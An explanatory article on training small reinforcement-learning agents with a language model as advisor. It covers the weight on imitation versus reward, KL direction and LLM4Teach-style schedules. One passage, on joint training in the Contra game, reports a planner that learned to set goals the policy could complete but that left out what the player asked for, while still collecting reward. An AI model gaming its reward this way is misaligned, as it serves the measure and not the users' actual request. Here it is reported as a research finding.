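# Imitating a language model's plans or learning from reward: how strongly to pull a policy toward the advice

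## Imitation, reward and the weight between them

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a program by trial and error. The program acts in an environment, receives a number called a reward when it does well, and shifts towards the behaviour that earned it. Since about 2023, several research groups have added a large language model to this process. The language model proposes steps towards the goal, and a much smaller program learns from both those proposals and its own rewards. After training, the small program usually acts alone, because querying a large model at every step is slow and expensive.

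The learner gets two training signals, the language model's plans and the reward, and they sometimes conflict. The weight a designer gives each signal affects how quickly the learner improves and how good it becomes, and perhaps how well it handles situations not covered in training. The language model is usually called the teacher and the learner the student. "Advisor" suits the language model better, because its proposals are often wrong and the student may end up outperforming it.

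### Learning from reward alone

In *Large Language Model as a Policy Teacher for Training Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2023) built tasks for a student agent in MiniGrid, a simulator of simple grid rooms. In one such task, a room contains a red key, a blue key and a locked blue door, and the student has to fetch the right key and open the door. The student's policy is the rule, here a small neural network, that gives a probability to each action in each situation, such as 0.2 for turning left and 0.5 for stepping forward. Training minimises the RL loss, which falls as the student's expected return rises. The return is the sum of the rewards in one attempt, with later rewards counting slightly less.

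Many RL algorithms train a second network, the critic, to estimate how much reward will follow from a given state. Suppose the critic predicts a return of 0.4 when the student stands at the door with the blue key, and the action "open" then earns a reward of 1. The action's advantage is 0.6, the amount by which it did better than expected. Hu and Sadigh (2023), in *Language Instructed Reinforcement Learning for Human-AI Coordination*, write the advantage as A = Q − V, the value of a particular action minus the average value of the state under the student's present policy. Training makes actions with a positive advantage more probable and the others less so. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common algorithm in this field, removes the incentive to move an action's probability far from what it was before the update, so that one lucky attempt cannot drastically change the policy.

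None of this machinery has any effect until the student finds some reward. If opening the door took ten particular moves in a row, and the student chose at random among six possible moves, it would succeed about once in 60 million tries. Real rooms are easier because many routes lead to the door, but without an advisor, the PPO student of Zhou and colleagues struggled even in the simplest of their four rooms. Another student could use options, which are ready-made skills such as "go to the door" that each carry out one intermediate step through many small actions, and it learned the tasks after more than 10,000 training iterations.

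Larger learners have the same problem. In *VH-GPO* (2026), the student is itself a language model, with 1.5 billion parameters, and it learns household tasks in ALFWorld, a text simulator. The algorithm scores several attempts at one task against each other, so the student learns nothing from the comparison when all of them fail and earn the same reward. One training term therefore has the student imitate a teacher's successful recovery from such a failure. Without that term, the success rate drops from 94.79% to 80.47%.

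### Copying the advisor

A language model can shorten the search. Given a description of the room, it may output "pick up the blue key", then "go to the door", then "open the door". Such intermediate results are called subgoals. The simplest way to use the advice is behavioural cloning, supervised training that raises the probability of the advisor's actions in the states where the advisor chose them. Rudner, Lu and colleagues (2022) point out in *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* that cloning needs no reward function. The usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the student gives to the advised action. The loss is 0.11 when that probability is 0.9 and 2.30 when it is 0.1, so every step provides a training signal, whether or not the student eventually opens the door.

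Cloning also reproduces the language model's mistakes. In the room with two keys and a blue door, the model used by Zhou and colleagues could mistakenly suggest picking up the red key. Acting alone, it earned an average return of 0.52, while a student that learned from both the model and the reward reached 0.77. *Reinforcement Learning from LLM-Generated (Suboptimal) Demonstrations* (2026) describes a different fault in a related task, where a language model wrote rules for an agent that sees only part of the room. Some of the rules made the agent go in circles or switch back and forth between actions.

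Czarnecki, Pascanu and colleagues (2019), in *Distilling Policy Distillation*, measured how much a flawed teacher harms its students. They generated 1,000 random grid worlds, took a competent teacher, and flipped its preferred action in a quarter of the states. Students that only copied this teacher levelled off at 2 to 4 points. Adding the true reward raised them to about 6.5, compared with the roughly 7 that the paper gives as the teacher's full performance. A student's reward can also rise at first as it gets closer to a flawed teacher, then fall as it copies the wrong decisions more exactly.

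It also matters which states the student learns from. Recordings of an advisor contain only the states that the advisor reaches, and a student that makes one mistake soon reaches a state with no example to follow. Many systems therefore let the student act and ask the advisor what it would do in the states that the student reaches. In the grid worlds of Czarnecki and colleagues, this recovered the teacher's full performance in about a third of the steps, on average.

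### One objective from two losses

Most of the methods that use both signals simply add them:

L = L_RL + λ · L_adherence

L_RL is the RL loss. L_adherence, the adherence loss, is any supervised term that falls as the student agrees more with the advisor. The adherence weight λ sets how strongly the student is pulled toward the advice. At λ = 0 the student learns from reward alone, and at a very large λ it is effectively cloning the advisor.

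This mixture predates its use with language models. *Kickstarting Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Schmitt, Hudson and colleagues, 2018) used it to train new game-playing agents with help from older ones. The student plays, and the teacher network receives the same observations. The adherence loss is the cross-entropy between their action distributions, which is the sum over all actions of the teacher's probability times the negative logarithm of the student's. If the teacher puts all its probability on one action, this equals the cloning loss.

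Schmitt and colleagues trained agents on a suite of 30 three-dimensional tasks, where a score of 100 means human performance. A small teacher had reached 39.7, and a larger network that learned from scratch reached 51.9 after 10 billion frames of play. When the large network also imitated the small teacher with a constant weight of 1, it scored 40.0 after the first billion frames, compared with 31.1 unaided, but it finished at 41.2, barely better than the teacher. Reducing the weight steadily from 1 to 0 over two billion frames raised the final score to 60.8. A strong pull toward the teacher can apparently speed up early learning but limit the student later. Reducing the weight does not always solve this, since a weight that started at 2 and took four billion frames to reach 0 left the student at 50.3, slightly below learning from scratch.

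Combining reward with imitation as Kickstarting does can prevent training from converging. The updates treat the visited states as fixed and adjust only what the student does in them, although the student's actions also determine which states come next. Czarnecki and colleagues proved that, in general, these updates are not the gradient of any single loss function. They also built a small example in which a student that follows both reward and teacher cycles forever, because the teacher can distinguish two states that look identical to the student. Subtracting the disagreement at the next step from the current action's reward fixes this. Researchers often force training to settle by lowering the learning rate or stopping early, so the problem may go unnoticed.

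### Two actions worked through

A single choice between two actions can illustrate what λ does. Suppose the advised action A earns a reward of 0.5 and the alternative B earns 1. The advisor gives A a probability of 0.9 and B a probability of 0.1, and these probabilities form the prior policy, p. Acting on the prior alone would earn 0.55 on average.

For the adherence loss take the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the student's policy π to the prior, KL(π‖p), which is the average of log(π(a)/p(a)) over the actions that the student takes. It is zero when the two agree and grows as they part. The student then maximises

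0.5 · π(A) + 1 · π(B) − λ · KL(π‖p)

and the best policy gives each action a probability proportional to p(a) · exp(r(a)/λ), where r(a) is the action's reward. Dymetman (2026), in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, has a short proof. Call that best policy π* and let Z be the number that makes its probabilities add up to 1. Substituting shows that the whole objective equals λ · log Z − λ · KL(π‖π*). The student cannot influence the left-hand term, and a KL divergence is never negative and vanishes only when the two policies coincide. So the maximum lies at π = π*. The formula has been familiar in control theory since the 2000s, and by Dymetman's account the people who fine-tune language models largely rediscovered it.

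At λ = 0.25, A's term is 0.9 × e², or 6.65, and B's is 0.1 × e⁴, or 5.46. B's share is 5.46 out of 12.11, or 0.45, so the student still chooses the worse action, A, slightly more often. B's share is only 0.15 at λ = 1 and rises to 0.94 at λ = 0.1. The two actions are equally likely when the reward gap equals λ times the logarithm of the prior's odds, a condition that *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) derives for any pair of actions. In this example, that happens at λ = 0.5 / ln 9, or about 0.23, and B is more likely at any lower λ. If the advisor had given B a probability of 0.01 instead of 0.1, λ would have to fall to about 0.11 before the student chose B as often as A.

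The reward enters the formula only as r/λ. If a designer multiplies all rewards by ten, the weight must also rise tenfold to keep the same balance. Readers therefore cannot compare a λ of 0.1 in one paper with a λ of 1 in another unless they know how each paper scales its rewards. When two actions earn the same reward, the exponentials cancel, and the student keeps the advisor's nine-to-one preference at any positive weight.

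The student never quite reaches the best policy. At λ = 0.1 it still picks A 6% of the time. *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that, on tasks that end in either success or failure, any positive weight on an imperfect advisor keeps the optimal student from succeeding every time, and a larger weight makes it fail more often.

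### The direction of the divergence

KL divergence is not symmetric. Reverse KL, written KL(π‖p), averages over the student's actions, while forward KL, written KL(p‖π), averages over the advisor's. Kickstarting's cross-entropy amounts to forward KL, because the two differ only by a term that depends only on the advisor. The table gives the probability that the best policy assigns to B under each divergence, first with the prior above and then with an advisor that gives B zero probability.

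| λ | Advisor gives B 0.1, reverse KL | Advisor gives B 0.1, forward KL | Advisor gives B 0, reverse KL | Advisor gives B 0, forward KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0 | 0.80 |

The direction of the KL divergence makes a moderate difference when the advisor gives B some probability, but when the advisor gives B zero, it determines whether the student can pick B at all. Reverse KL then contains the logarithm of π(B) divided by zero, so any probability on B incurs an infinite penalty, and the student never picks B at any positive weight λ. Under the cross-entropy form, the student maximises 0.5 · π(A) + π(B) + λ · log π(A). Raising π(A) by a small amount lowers the reward by half that amount and raises the agreement term by λ/π(A) times that amount. These effects balance at π(A) = 2λ, provided that λ is below 0.5.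 At λ = 0.1, the student picks A 20% of the time and B 80% of the time.

Zeros of this kind are easy to produce by accident. Zhou and colleagues estimated their language model's probabilities by asking it the same question several times, so any option missing from the replies got a probability of zero. Their adherence loss stays finite in that case because it is a cross-entropy from advisor to student. Very small probabilities also cause problems. Rudner and colleagues studied reverse KL in simulated robot control, using neural networks trained to imitate expert demonstrations as the prior. In situations far from any demonstration, these networks became more certain of their actions when they should have become less certain. The penalty for deviating was therefore largest where the demonstrations gave the advice the least support, and learning became slow and unstable.

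Textbooks describe reverse KL as settling on one of several good solutions and forward KL as covering them all. GX-Chen and colleagues argue that this no longer holds once the objective includes a reward, and that the KL weight and the size of the rewards then matter more than the KL direction. Results from language models are mixed. In *Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward* (2025), forward KL did much better than reverse. The paper attributes this to its reference policy, a rough construction that a student should not match too closely. In *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026), reverse KL did better on mathematical reasoning, probably because forward KL kept the student's choices more spread out than the task required. Both explanations came after the results, and the two settings differ too much for a direct comparison.

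### What the formula leaves open

The combined objective does not specify what the student copies. A student that copies the advisor's actions also copies moves that go in circles. It can instead copy subgoals such as "pick up the blue key", in which case the student or an option chooses the route. Zhou and colleagues use an intermediate approach in which the language model chooses among five options, each option proposes a move, and the student copies the resulting mixture of moves. An advisor with a critic can also provide its values, which are estimates of how promising each state is. Czarnecki and colleagues show how to turn these into extra reward without changing which policy is best, so bad estimates slow the student's learning but do not permanently mislead it.

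Designers also have to decide when to end the pull. In kickstarting, the weight goes to zero, after which the student learns from the reward alone and the permanent shortfall in the two-action example disappears. Other systems keep the pull throughout, which sometimes helps preserve earlier skills. *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* reports on language models that learned mathematics first and general chat afterwards. A constant forward-KL pull towards the mathematics-trained version prevented 45% to 73% of the loss in mathematics performance that occurred without any pull. Reverse KL prevented 68% of the loss in the smallest model, but the largest model did worse at mathematics with it than with no pull.

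Finally, following the advice can be a means to reward or part of the aim. For Schmitt and colleagues it is only a means, so a student is free to disregard the advisor and open the door. For Hu and Sadigh, who train agents to play cooperative games with people, it is part of the aim. Such games often allow many conventions that score equally well, and an agent is of little use to a human partner who doesn't know which one it follows. The person therefore states a convention in plain words, a language model turns the words into a prior policy, and the pull towards that prior leads the agent to adopt the convention. The tie in the two-action example suggests why this need not reduce reward much, because the prior's preference between equally rewarding actions survives even at a small weight.

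## Copying and improving subgoals stated in language

A student that copies subgoals has more freedom than one that copies moves, since it can take any route to the blue key, but the words still have to be turned into movement. *Hierarchical reinforcement learning with natural language subgoals* (Ahuja, Kopparapu and colleagues, 2023) divides the job between two neural networks. A high-level policy generates a short command based on the scene, and a low-level policy moves an avatar based on that command. The high-level policy is the student, and it learns from both human-written commands and reward. The researchers varied the weight on each.

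### Commands from people

The advisor here is a person, not a language model. Pairs of people played in a simulated three-dimensional world. One of them, the Solver, controlled the only avatar. The other, the Setter, watched and typed instructions into a chat window. Each recording therefore demonstrates both what to do next and how to do it.

The researchers first trained the low-level policy by behavioural cloning of the Solvers, so it learned to reproduce a Solver's movements from the images so far and the current instruction. They then froze it. If both networks had kept learning together, the meaning of an instruction such as "pick up the box" might have drifted. Because the low-level policy is frozen, the high-level policy has to use phrases that people use, so an observer can read its plan as it unfolds.

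In all four test tasks, the avatar must reach a golden apple behind one of two gates. A gate opens when the avatar places an object of the right colour, the key, on the gate's sensor. The keys lie on a different level from the gates, so the avatar must choose a key before it commits to a gate and cannot try them all. In the two easy tasks, a single key lies in front of the avatar. The two hard tasks add other objects, and the avatar must go and look at the sensor, whose colour changes every episode, to learn which object to take. One easy and one hard task also have apples behind both gates, although the available keys open only one.

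### The two terms

The high-level policy minimises

L = w_BC · L_BC + w_RL · L_RL

For a recorded step at which the Setter's command was g and the images so far were o, the imitation term is

L_BC = −ln π(g | o)

This is the usual cloning loss, applied to whole commands instead of moves. The RL term has a similar form, but it uses commands that the student issued itself:

L_RL = −(R − V) · ln π(g | o)

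R is the return that followed the command and V is the critic's estimate of it, so R − V estimates the command's advantage. (The printed formula omits the brackets and the minus sign, evidently by mistake.) The student issues one command every eight time steps, and the frozen low-level policy is effectively part of its environment. A 400-step episode therefore has only 50 decisions, which makes it easier to work out which ones led to the reward.

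Dividing the whole loss by w_RL changes only its scale, so the ratio w_BC/w_RL is the adherence weight λ. Ahuja and colleagues note that the two losses have different natural sizes, so a ratio of 1 does not mean an equal pull. Their imitation term differs from the one in kickstarting because the Setters' commands exist only for the states in the recordings, while in kickstarting the teacher's advice covered states that the student had reached.

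### Each term alone, and both together

The student learned none of the four tasks within the training budget when either weight was zero, but it learned quickly with both terms. With ratios of 1,000 to 1 in either direction, students did reasonably well on the easy tasks but not on the hard ones. Comparable weights worked best. The paper presents these results as curves, without printed scores.

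It is fairly clear why reward alone fails. Commands can be up to 24 tokens long, so a student that picks tokens at random will hardly ever produce one that the low-level policy can use, let alone the right series of them. Without reward, R − V stays close to zero and the RL term gives almost no direction. This may also explain why imitation helps at a thousandth of the RL term's weight, since the RL term has little effect until the first rewards arrive.

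It is harder to explain why imitation alone failed, but the trained agent's commands suggest a reason. Ahuja and colleagues recorded 80 episodes, 20 for each task, and counted the common commands. The hard tasks took more commands, and more varied ones. The agent used "drop it" much more often on these tasks, probably because the low-level policy had picked up the wrong object. It also used "move back" and "move forward" much more often, which may have helped the avatar look around. The Setters were instructing people, who presumably made fewer such mistakes, so their recordings would contain few examples of how to recover from them. Reward can teach the student to issue a correction when this particular low-level policy makes a mistake.

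Another comparison suggests that the commands help only if they control the avatar. The researchers trained a single network on the same recordings, with reward, imitation of the Solvers' movements and a side task of predicting the Setters' commands. The network learned the easy tasks but not the hard ones, and changing the weight on the side task to 0 or 5 either made no difference or worsened its performance.

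These results rule out extreme weights, but the tested ratios are too far apart to identify the best one. The weights also stayed fixed during training, so the experiment cannot show whether the student would have performed better by the end if the imitation term had faded, as it did in kickstarting. The student was also tested on the same tasks it had trained on.

### Imitation with no reward to correct it

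*Sub-Goal Distillation* (Hashemzadeh, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2024) kept the two levels but dropped the reward term. The students are two language models of about 770 million parameters, small enough to run on one machine. The setting is ScienceWorld, a text simulator with 30 types of elementary science task, such as boiling a substance or finding out whether a plant's trait is dominant. Each attempt scores between 0 and 100, depending on how much of the task the agent completes.

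The advisor, ChatGPT, divides a path that an expert has already taken into segments and labels each in the style of a computer command, such as "NavigateTo(kitchen)". On long paths it sometimes omits or adds actions. A program therefore finds the smallest set of edits that restores the expert's path, deletes the extra actions and has ChatGPT label the missing ones. One student then learns by cloning to produce the next label, and the other learns to produce the next action given the label. Neither student needs ChatGPT after training.

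The pair averaged 65.43 on new variations of the training tasks. A model that cloned the expert's actions without subgoals averaged 46.25, and one that could also call on ChatGPT when it got stuck averaged 62.22. (The paper's text gives the gain over plain cloning as 16.7 points, but the scores in its results table differ by 19.2.) Subgoals also helped on unfamiliar tasks. When Hashemzadeh and colleagues trained on only one or two task types from each branch of science, the score on the remaining types was 27.72 with subgoals and 15.25 without.

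So imitation alone can work, even though it achieved nothing at the gates. Two differences between the settings probably matter. In ScienceWorld, "move jug to sink" is a single action rather than a long series of movements, and both students learn from the same expert paths. A poor low-level policy is therefore less likely to spoil a good plan.

An agent trained only by imitation cannot learn that a subgoal was a mistake. In one task, the agent had to fill a jug with water in the kitchen. It reached the kitchen, but the subgoal model then produced "FocusOn(fountain)", the action model carried it out, and the game ended with a score of 0. On this task type the agent averaged 5.6, while the model without subgoals averaged 59.5. In a boiling task, the substance was in a room where it had never been during training. The subgoal model sent the agent to the bedroom instead of the workshop, and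 the agent used up its remaining steps. Neither model's loss includes the game score, so further training on the same recordings would not make those subgoals less likely.

Such errors hurt performance badly because the action model follows even bad subgoals. The average score fell to 6.4 when the subgoal was random at every step, but was 39.1 when it was random only at the start, so the agent can often recover if good subgoals follow. Hashemzadeh and colleagues suggest updating the agent from reward as future work, but warn that this could erase skills it has learned.

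### Fitting the planner to the policy

Hashemzadeh and colleagues trained their subgoal model only on recordings, so it never learned which subgoals the action model could carry out. The high-level policy at the gates did learn this from reward, but the low-level policy was frozen and could not improve. A planner and a policy can also adapt to each other, with the planner learning what the policy can do while the policy trains on the planner's goals. *Building Open-Ended Embodied Agent via Language-Policy Bidirectional Adaptation* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2024) does this in Contra, a team shooting game. The planner, a language model with six billion parameters, turns a player's instruction into a goal that sets some of 68 attributes, such as speed, posture and whether an enemy can see the agent. The policy is trained with PPO to achieve those settings.

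The planner and the policy learn separately at first. The policy first learns to survive and fight without goals. When Zhai and colleagues then trained it to follow goals, it got worse at these basics, so they added a KL penalty that applies only when the policy has no goal. The penalty pulls the policy's action probabilities towards those of the earlier policy, not towards the planner's advice. They compared training with and without the penalty by reward per step and by the number of enemies knocked down and killed, again in curves without printed scores. They made this comparison before training the two networks together, so it gives no evidence about joint training without the penalty.

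In joint training, the policy trains on the planner's goals, and the planner earns reward when the policy completes them. The planner also gains two points if its goal contains a part that the instruction plainly requires, loses two if it doesn't, and loses points for bad formatting. Even so, the planner came to set goals that the policy could complete but that left out what the player had asked for, and it kept earning reward because the policy completed them. To counter this, the researchers reset the planner's parameters at regular intervals but did not reset the policy. Goal completion dropped abruptly at each reset and then recovered, with an upward trend over the run.

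Joint training mostly helped with goals of two to four parts. Single-part goals were already easy, and goals of five or more parts remained too hard. Some plans also became more sensible. For "Get down, stay hidden", the planner's subgoals at first specified only a prone position and zero speed, and later added that no enemy should see the agent. Over training, the planner also set more conditions on the agent's own state and fewer on other players, whom the agent cannot directly control. That is a reasonable adjustment, but a planner that had learned to set easier subgoals would shift in the same direction. The test on unseen goals cannot distinguish these explanations, because it also took place before joint training. In that test, the policy did better on new combinations of known goals than a policy trained with a standard method that relabels failed attempts as successes at other goals.

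### Learning which plans work

*Self-Guided Plan Extraction for Instruction-Following Tasks with Goal-Conditional Reinforcement Learning* (Volovikova, Sorokin and colleagues, 2026) judges each plan by whether it leads to the instructed goals. Its system, SuperIgor, plays in a two-dimensional world modelled on Minecraft. An instruction may name one goal, such as crafting a furnace, or combine several. An attempt succeeds only if the agent achieves every named goal and nothing extra. A planner therefore gains nothing by substituting an easier goal, which removes the incentive behind the drift in Contra.

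The planner, a language model with 14 billion parameters, first lists the subtasks that occur in the instructions and predicts their required order. It uses these predictions to generate at most 20 alternative plans for each instruction. A PPO policy learns to carry out the plans one step at a time. The policy also determines when each step is done, and it receives reward only at the end. To make learning from this reward feasible, training begins with single-step plans and adds a longer plan once the policy reaches a 70% success rate on all but one of its steps.

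Next, the policy tries ten plans from 50 different starting points each. The plans that succeed more often become the preferred members of pairs, and the planner learns from these pairs by direct preference optimisation (DPO). As the paper writes it, the loss for a better plan x⁺ and a worse plan x⁻ is

−ln σ(β · (ln π(x⁺) − ln π(x⁻)))

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1 and β is 0.5. The loss is 0.69 when the planner gives both plans the same probability, and it falls to 0.31 when the better plan's log-probability is ahead by 2. The policy then trains on the planner's new favourites. DPO worked somewhat better here than training the planner on success rates directly, with a validation success rate of 0.21 against 0.18. Volovikova and colleagues think this is because some instructions are much harder than others, so comparing plans for the same instruction is more informative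 than comparing raw scores.

After two cycles, the success rate had risen from 0.34 to 0.43 on single goals and from about 0.06 to 0.21 on combined ones. Policies that received only the instruction reached at most 0.19 and 0.08, respectively. Much of the advantage comes from the ordered plans and the gradual curriculum. On single goals, removing either left the first-cycle success rate below 0.1, while removing DPO lowered the second-cycle rate only from 0.45 to 0.39.

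The best evidence for revising the planner is a comparison at equal training length. The "new objects" test uses pairs of goals that the policy had practised separately but never in the same instruction.

| Planner | Combined goals seen in training | New combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 0.30 | 0.11 |
| Fixed, with poor plans filtered out | 0.34 | 0.10 |
| Revised by DPO | 0.36 | 0.17 |

Tripling the training steps with a fixed planner did not close the gap, and success on the training tasks stayed at about 0.3. Filtering raised the training score but not the score on new combinations, perhaps because the policy saw a narrower range of plans.

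Volovikova and colleagues also argue that their policy generalises better than one trained on plans written by people. The score with human plans fell from 0.43 on combined goals to about 0.22 on new combinations, while the score of their policy fell from 0.21 to between 0.12 and 0.17. But human plans still gave the higher score on new combinations. The paper's table also gives their policy a starting score of 0.36, not the 0.21 reported elsewhere in the paper, and a drop from 0.36 to 0.17 is about as steep as the one with human plans. The test is also milder than the experiments that compare imitation and RL under new rules, because it leaves the rules of the world unchanged.

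In this role, DPO has its own bias toward plans that the policy can learn early. The paper acknowledges that DPO demotes plans with little early progress without establishing that they are wrong. A sound plan may therefore be demoted because it needs a skill the policy has not yet acquired.

### Following a plan, having a good plan and succeeding

When one of these agents fails, the success rate does not show whether it ignored good advice or followed bad advice. A designer might raise the adherence weight in the first case, but a higher weight would do harm in the second. Designers therefore need to measure adherence separately from the quality of the plan and the outcome.

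*Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (Oota, Herrera and colleagues, 2026) makes such measurements on language models that write a plan and then act on it themselves. The work has no student or adherence loss, but the same distinctions apply. A second language model scores plan quality from 0 to 3. A plan scores 3 if it is feasible, efficient and well ordered and covers the goal, 2 if it is workable with minor faults, 1 if it has gaps or errors that could prevent success, and 0 if it is infeasible or misses the point. The judge sees the goal, the available tools and the original plan, but not what happened afterwards, so a lucky outcome cannot improve the score. A separate call to the judge rates adherence, also on a four-point scale. The paper also reports adherence more directly, as the share of planned steps that the agent completed.

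The following results are for one model, DeepSeek-V4, on the household tasks of ALFWorld, with four ways of organising the work.

| How the agent uses plans | Plan quality (0–3) | Planned steps completed | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows one fixed plan | 2.75 | 87% | 55% |
| Revises the plan after each step | 2.84 | 100% | 64% |
| Splits the task into subgoals for separate workers | 2.72 | 81% | 85% |
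| Tries several plans and keeps the best attempt | 2.53 | nearly 100% | 91% |

The agent with the best-rated plans completed every step but solved fewer tasks than the agent that completed the smallest share of its steps. Differences between the methods explain some of this. Plans divided among workers had about 13 steps, and the agent often ran out of time before finishing them. An agent that keeps rewriting its plan can easily match the latest version. The agent in the last row had three or four attempts at each task, which helps regardless of plan quality. Within each method, the correlation between plan quality scores and task success never exceeded 0.18, perhaps partly because the scores cluster near the top of the scale and vary little.

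A model often fails to follow its own plan when the plan is only included in the prompt. On three of the four benchmarks, between 12% and 45% of runs carried out all the checkable steps in order. Runs followed longer plans less often. On ALFWorld, the rate was 37% to 50% for plans of four or five steps and 5% to 21% for plans of six or seven.

Adherence is also hard to judge. Two people who independently checked 100 runs agreed on 71% of them. Their Cohen's kappa was only 0.35, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The automatic checker agreed with each of them about as well as they agreed with each other. Small differences in adherence between two systems therefore mean little.

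### Telling a bad subgoal from bad execution

An agent may fail because its subgoal made no sense or because it pursued a sensible subgoal badly. Measurements can separate these failures after the fact, but training can also use the distinction as it goes along. In *HIPIF* (Diao, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a single language model proposes its own subgoals and carries them out, learning by RL without an outside advisor. Both kinds of failure receive the same final reward, so *HIPIF* uses simple rules to apply separate penalties to individual steps.

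Two of the rules concern the subgoal. One penalises a subgoal that names an object or container absent from the surroundings. The other applies only to attempts that eventually succeed, and penalises any subgoal whose last observation signals failure, such as "Nothing happens". Without this rule, the final success would reward useless subgoals along with useful ones. A third rule concerns execution, and penalises the model for repeating an action under the same subgoal and getting the same response. Each step's score is the final reward plus any penalties at that step, and training compares it with the scores of other steps in a group of attempts at the same task.

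With a model of three billion parameters, the full system succeeded on 96.1% of ALFWorld tasks, compared with 90.3% when Diao and colleagues removed these penalties and the one for malformed output. On ScienceWorld the figures were 64.8% and 57.0%. The agent also needed fewer steps in ALFWorld, averaging 16.5 instead of 20.7. Because they removed all the penalties at once, it is unclear how much of the gain comes from catching bad subgoals and how much from catching bad execution. A designer can also reward completed subgoals instead of penalising faulty ones, as Wang, Gooding and colleagues (2026) did for web browsing in *A Subgoal-driven Framework for Improving Long-Horizon LLM Agents*.

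The rules catch only visible errors. In the room with two keys and a blue door, "pick up the red key" would incur no penalty, because the red key is present and the agent can pick it up on the first attempt without repeating itself. Only the reward for opening the door can show that the subgoal was wrong, and the agent has to open the door with the blue key at least once before it can learn from that reward.

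## A language model imitated early and then dropped (LLM4Teach)

LLM4Teach, which Zhou and colleagues tested in the room with two keys, gets the student to the door sooner by having it imitate a language model at first. It then removes the language model, and the student learns from reward alone.

LLM4Teach appeared in November 2023 and at the AI conference IJCAI in 2024. It was an early attempt to use a general-purpose language model as the teacher in kickstarting. Schmitt and colleagues had to train a teacher network before it could help a student, whereas a language model can give advice, though less reliably, on a task it has not been trained on. In MiniGrid, the teacher was ChatGLM-turbo, which had 130 billion parameters, and the student had 24,000.

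### From replies to action probabilities

In each training iteration, the student first attempts the task ten times using its current policy. A program then describes every state the student reached by filling in a text template, for instance "Agent sees a red key, a blue key, a blue door". The language model is prompted to summarise the scene, reason about it and choose one of five options: explore, go to, pick up, drop or open. Every option except "explore" also needs an object, such as the blue key.

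The share of the model's repeated replies that name an option becomes that option's probability, and the advice for a state s is

p(a | s) = Σₖ P(k | s) · πₖ(a | s)

Here P(k | s) is the probability of option k, and πₖ(a | s) is the probability that option k gives to action a. In MiniGrid, each option always proposes a single move. Suppose five of ten replies are "pick up the blue key", three are "explore" and two are "pick up the red key". If the blue key lies to the left and the other two options lead forward, the advice is 0.5 for turning left and 0.5 for stepping forward. The student copies only these numbers, so it cannot distinguish advice to explore from advice to fetch the wrong key.

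This advice is used in the combined loss from the opening section. In Habitat, a simulator of household robots, Zhou and colleagues replaced the cross-entropy in that loss with the Wasserstein distance. This distance measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other, so it stays finite when distributions over continuous arm movements do not overlap.

### The schedule

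The adherence weight depends on the iteration number i:

- λ = λ₀ − k·i until iteration i₁
- λ = λ_c from i₁ to i₂
- λ = 0 after i₂

In MiniGrid, the weight fell from 10 to 0.1 over the first 1,000 iterations, stayed at 0.1 for another 1,000 and then dropped to zero. Training continued without the advisor until iteration 10,000 on the simplest task and 20,000 on the others.

The two-action example from the opening section roughly illustrates the effect of these weights. With a forward-KL pull, a weight of 10 gives the better action a probability of 10%, the same as the advisor does. The probability rises to 82% at a weight of 0.1 and 100% at a weight of zero. The student therefore mostly imitates the advisor at first, and reward influences it more than the advice does during the plateau.

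The Habitat experiment used the same two weights, with the plateau lasting from 5 million to 10 million iterations. Its training curves also end at 10 million, so the student's reported training includes a weak pull toward the advisor throughout the second half and no period of learning from reward alone.

### Results on five tasks

The four MiniGrid tasks all require the student to unlock an exit. SimpleDoorKey has one key to find, and ColoredDoorKey is the task with the red and blue keys. LavaDoorKey adds lava squares that end the attempt, and DivergedDoorKey has two exit doors, either of which the student can use. In the Habitat task, Nav & Pick, a robot with a wheeled base and an arm has to drive to a table without collisions and pick up an object. The advisor there was Vicuna-7b, a model with seven billion parameters.

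The table shows success rates at the end of training, with average returns in brackets. Zhou and colleagues measured them over 1,000 test runs per MiniGrid task and 100 runs in Habitat.

| Task | Advisor alone | Options chosen by RL, no language model | Student |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleDoorKey | 100% (0.87) | 96.0% (0.70) | 96.4% (0.81) |
| LavaDoorKey | 54.6% (0.48) | 85.1% (0.63) | 90.9% (0.75) |
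| ColoredDoorKey | 46.8% (0.40) | 95.8% (0.74) | 94.0% (0.78) |
| DivergedDoorKey | 37.2% (0.19) | 98.0% (0.59) | 93.1% (0.53) |
| Nav & Pick | 62% (2.18) | 12% (−1.51) | 69% (2.39) |

A PPO student with neither options nor advice succeeded in at most 10.1% of runs on any task.

For ColoredDoorKey, the average returns in the opening section, 0.52 for the advisor and 0.77 for the student, come from the paper's main text. The table uses the appendix's figures, 0.40 and 0.78. The paper does not explain why the advisor's two figures differ. The 0.52 is an average over 500 test runs, and MiniGrid returns lie between 0 and 1, so a gap of 0.12 between two samples of that size is too large to be chance. With either figure, the student did much better than the advisor. On SimpleDoorKey, the student did slightly worse than the advisor, because the advisor already succeeded every time.

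### Soft and hard advice

Zhou and colleagues call their probabilities soft instructions, while hard instructions name a single option. Soft instructions led to faster learning on DivergedDoorKey, where a language model might reasonably suggest either door. It made little difference whether the probabilities came from asking the model repeatedly or from reading its own probabilities for the relevant words. The second method needs only one query but requires access to the model's internals.

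Training can require a very large number of queries to the language model. Ten attempts per iteration, at about 35 steps each, produce about 700,000 states over 2,000 iterations, and each state needs several replies unless the program reuses answers for identical descriptions. *Large Language Model Integration with Reinforcement Learning to Augment Decision-Making* (2025), which reused the LLM4Teach loss in network defence, notes that querying the model once per possible action becomes inefficient when there are many actions.

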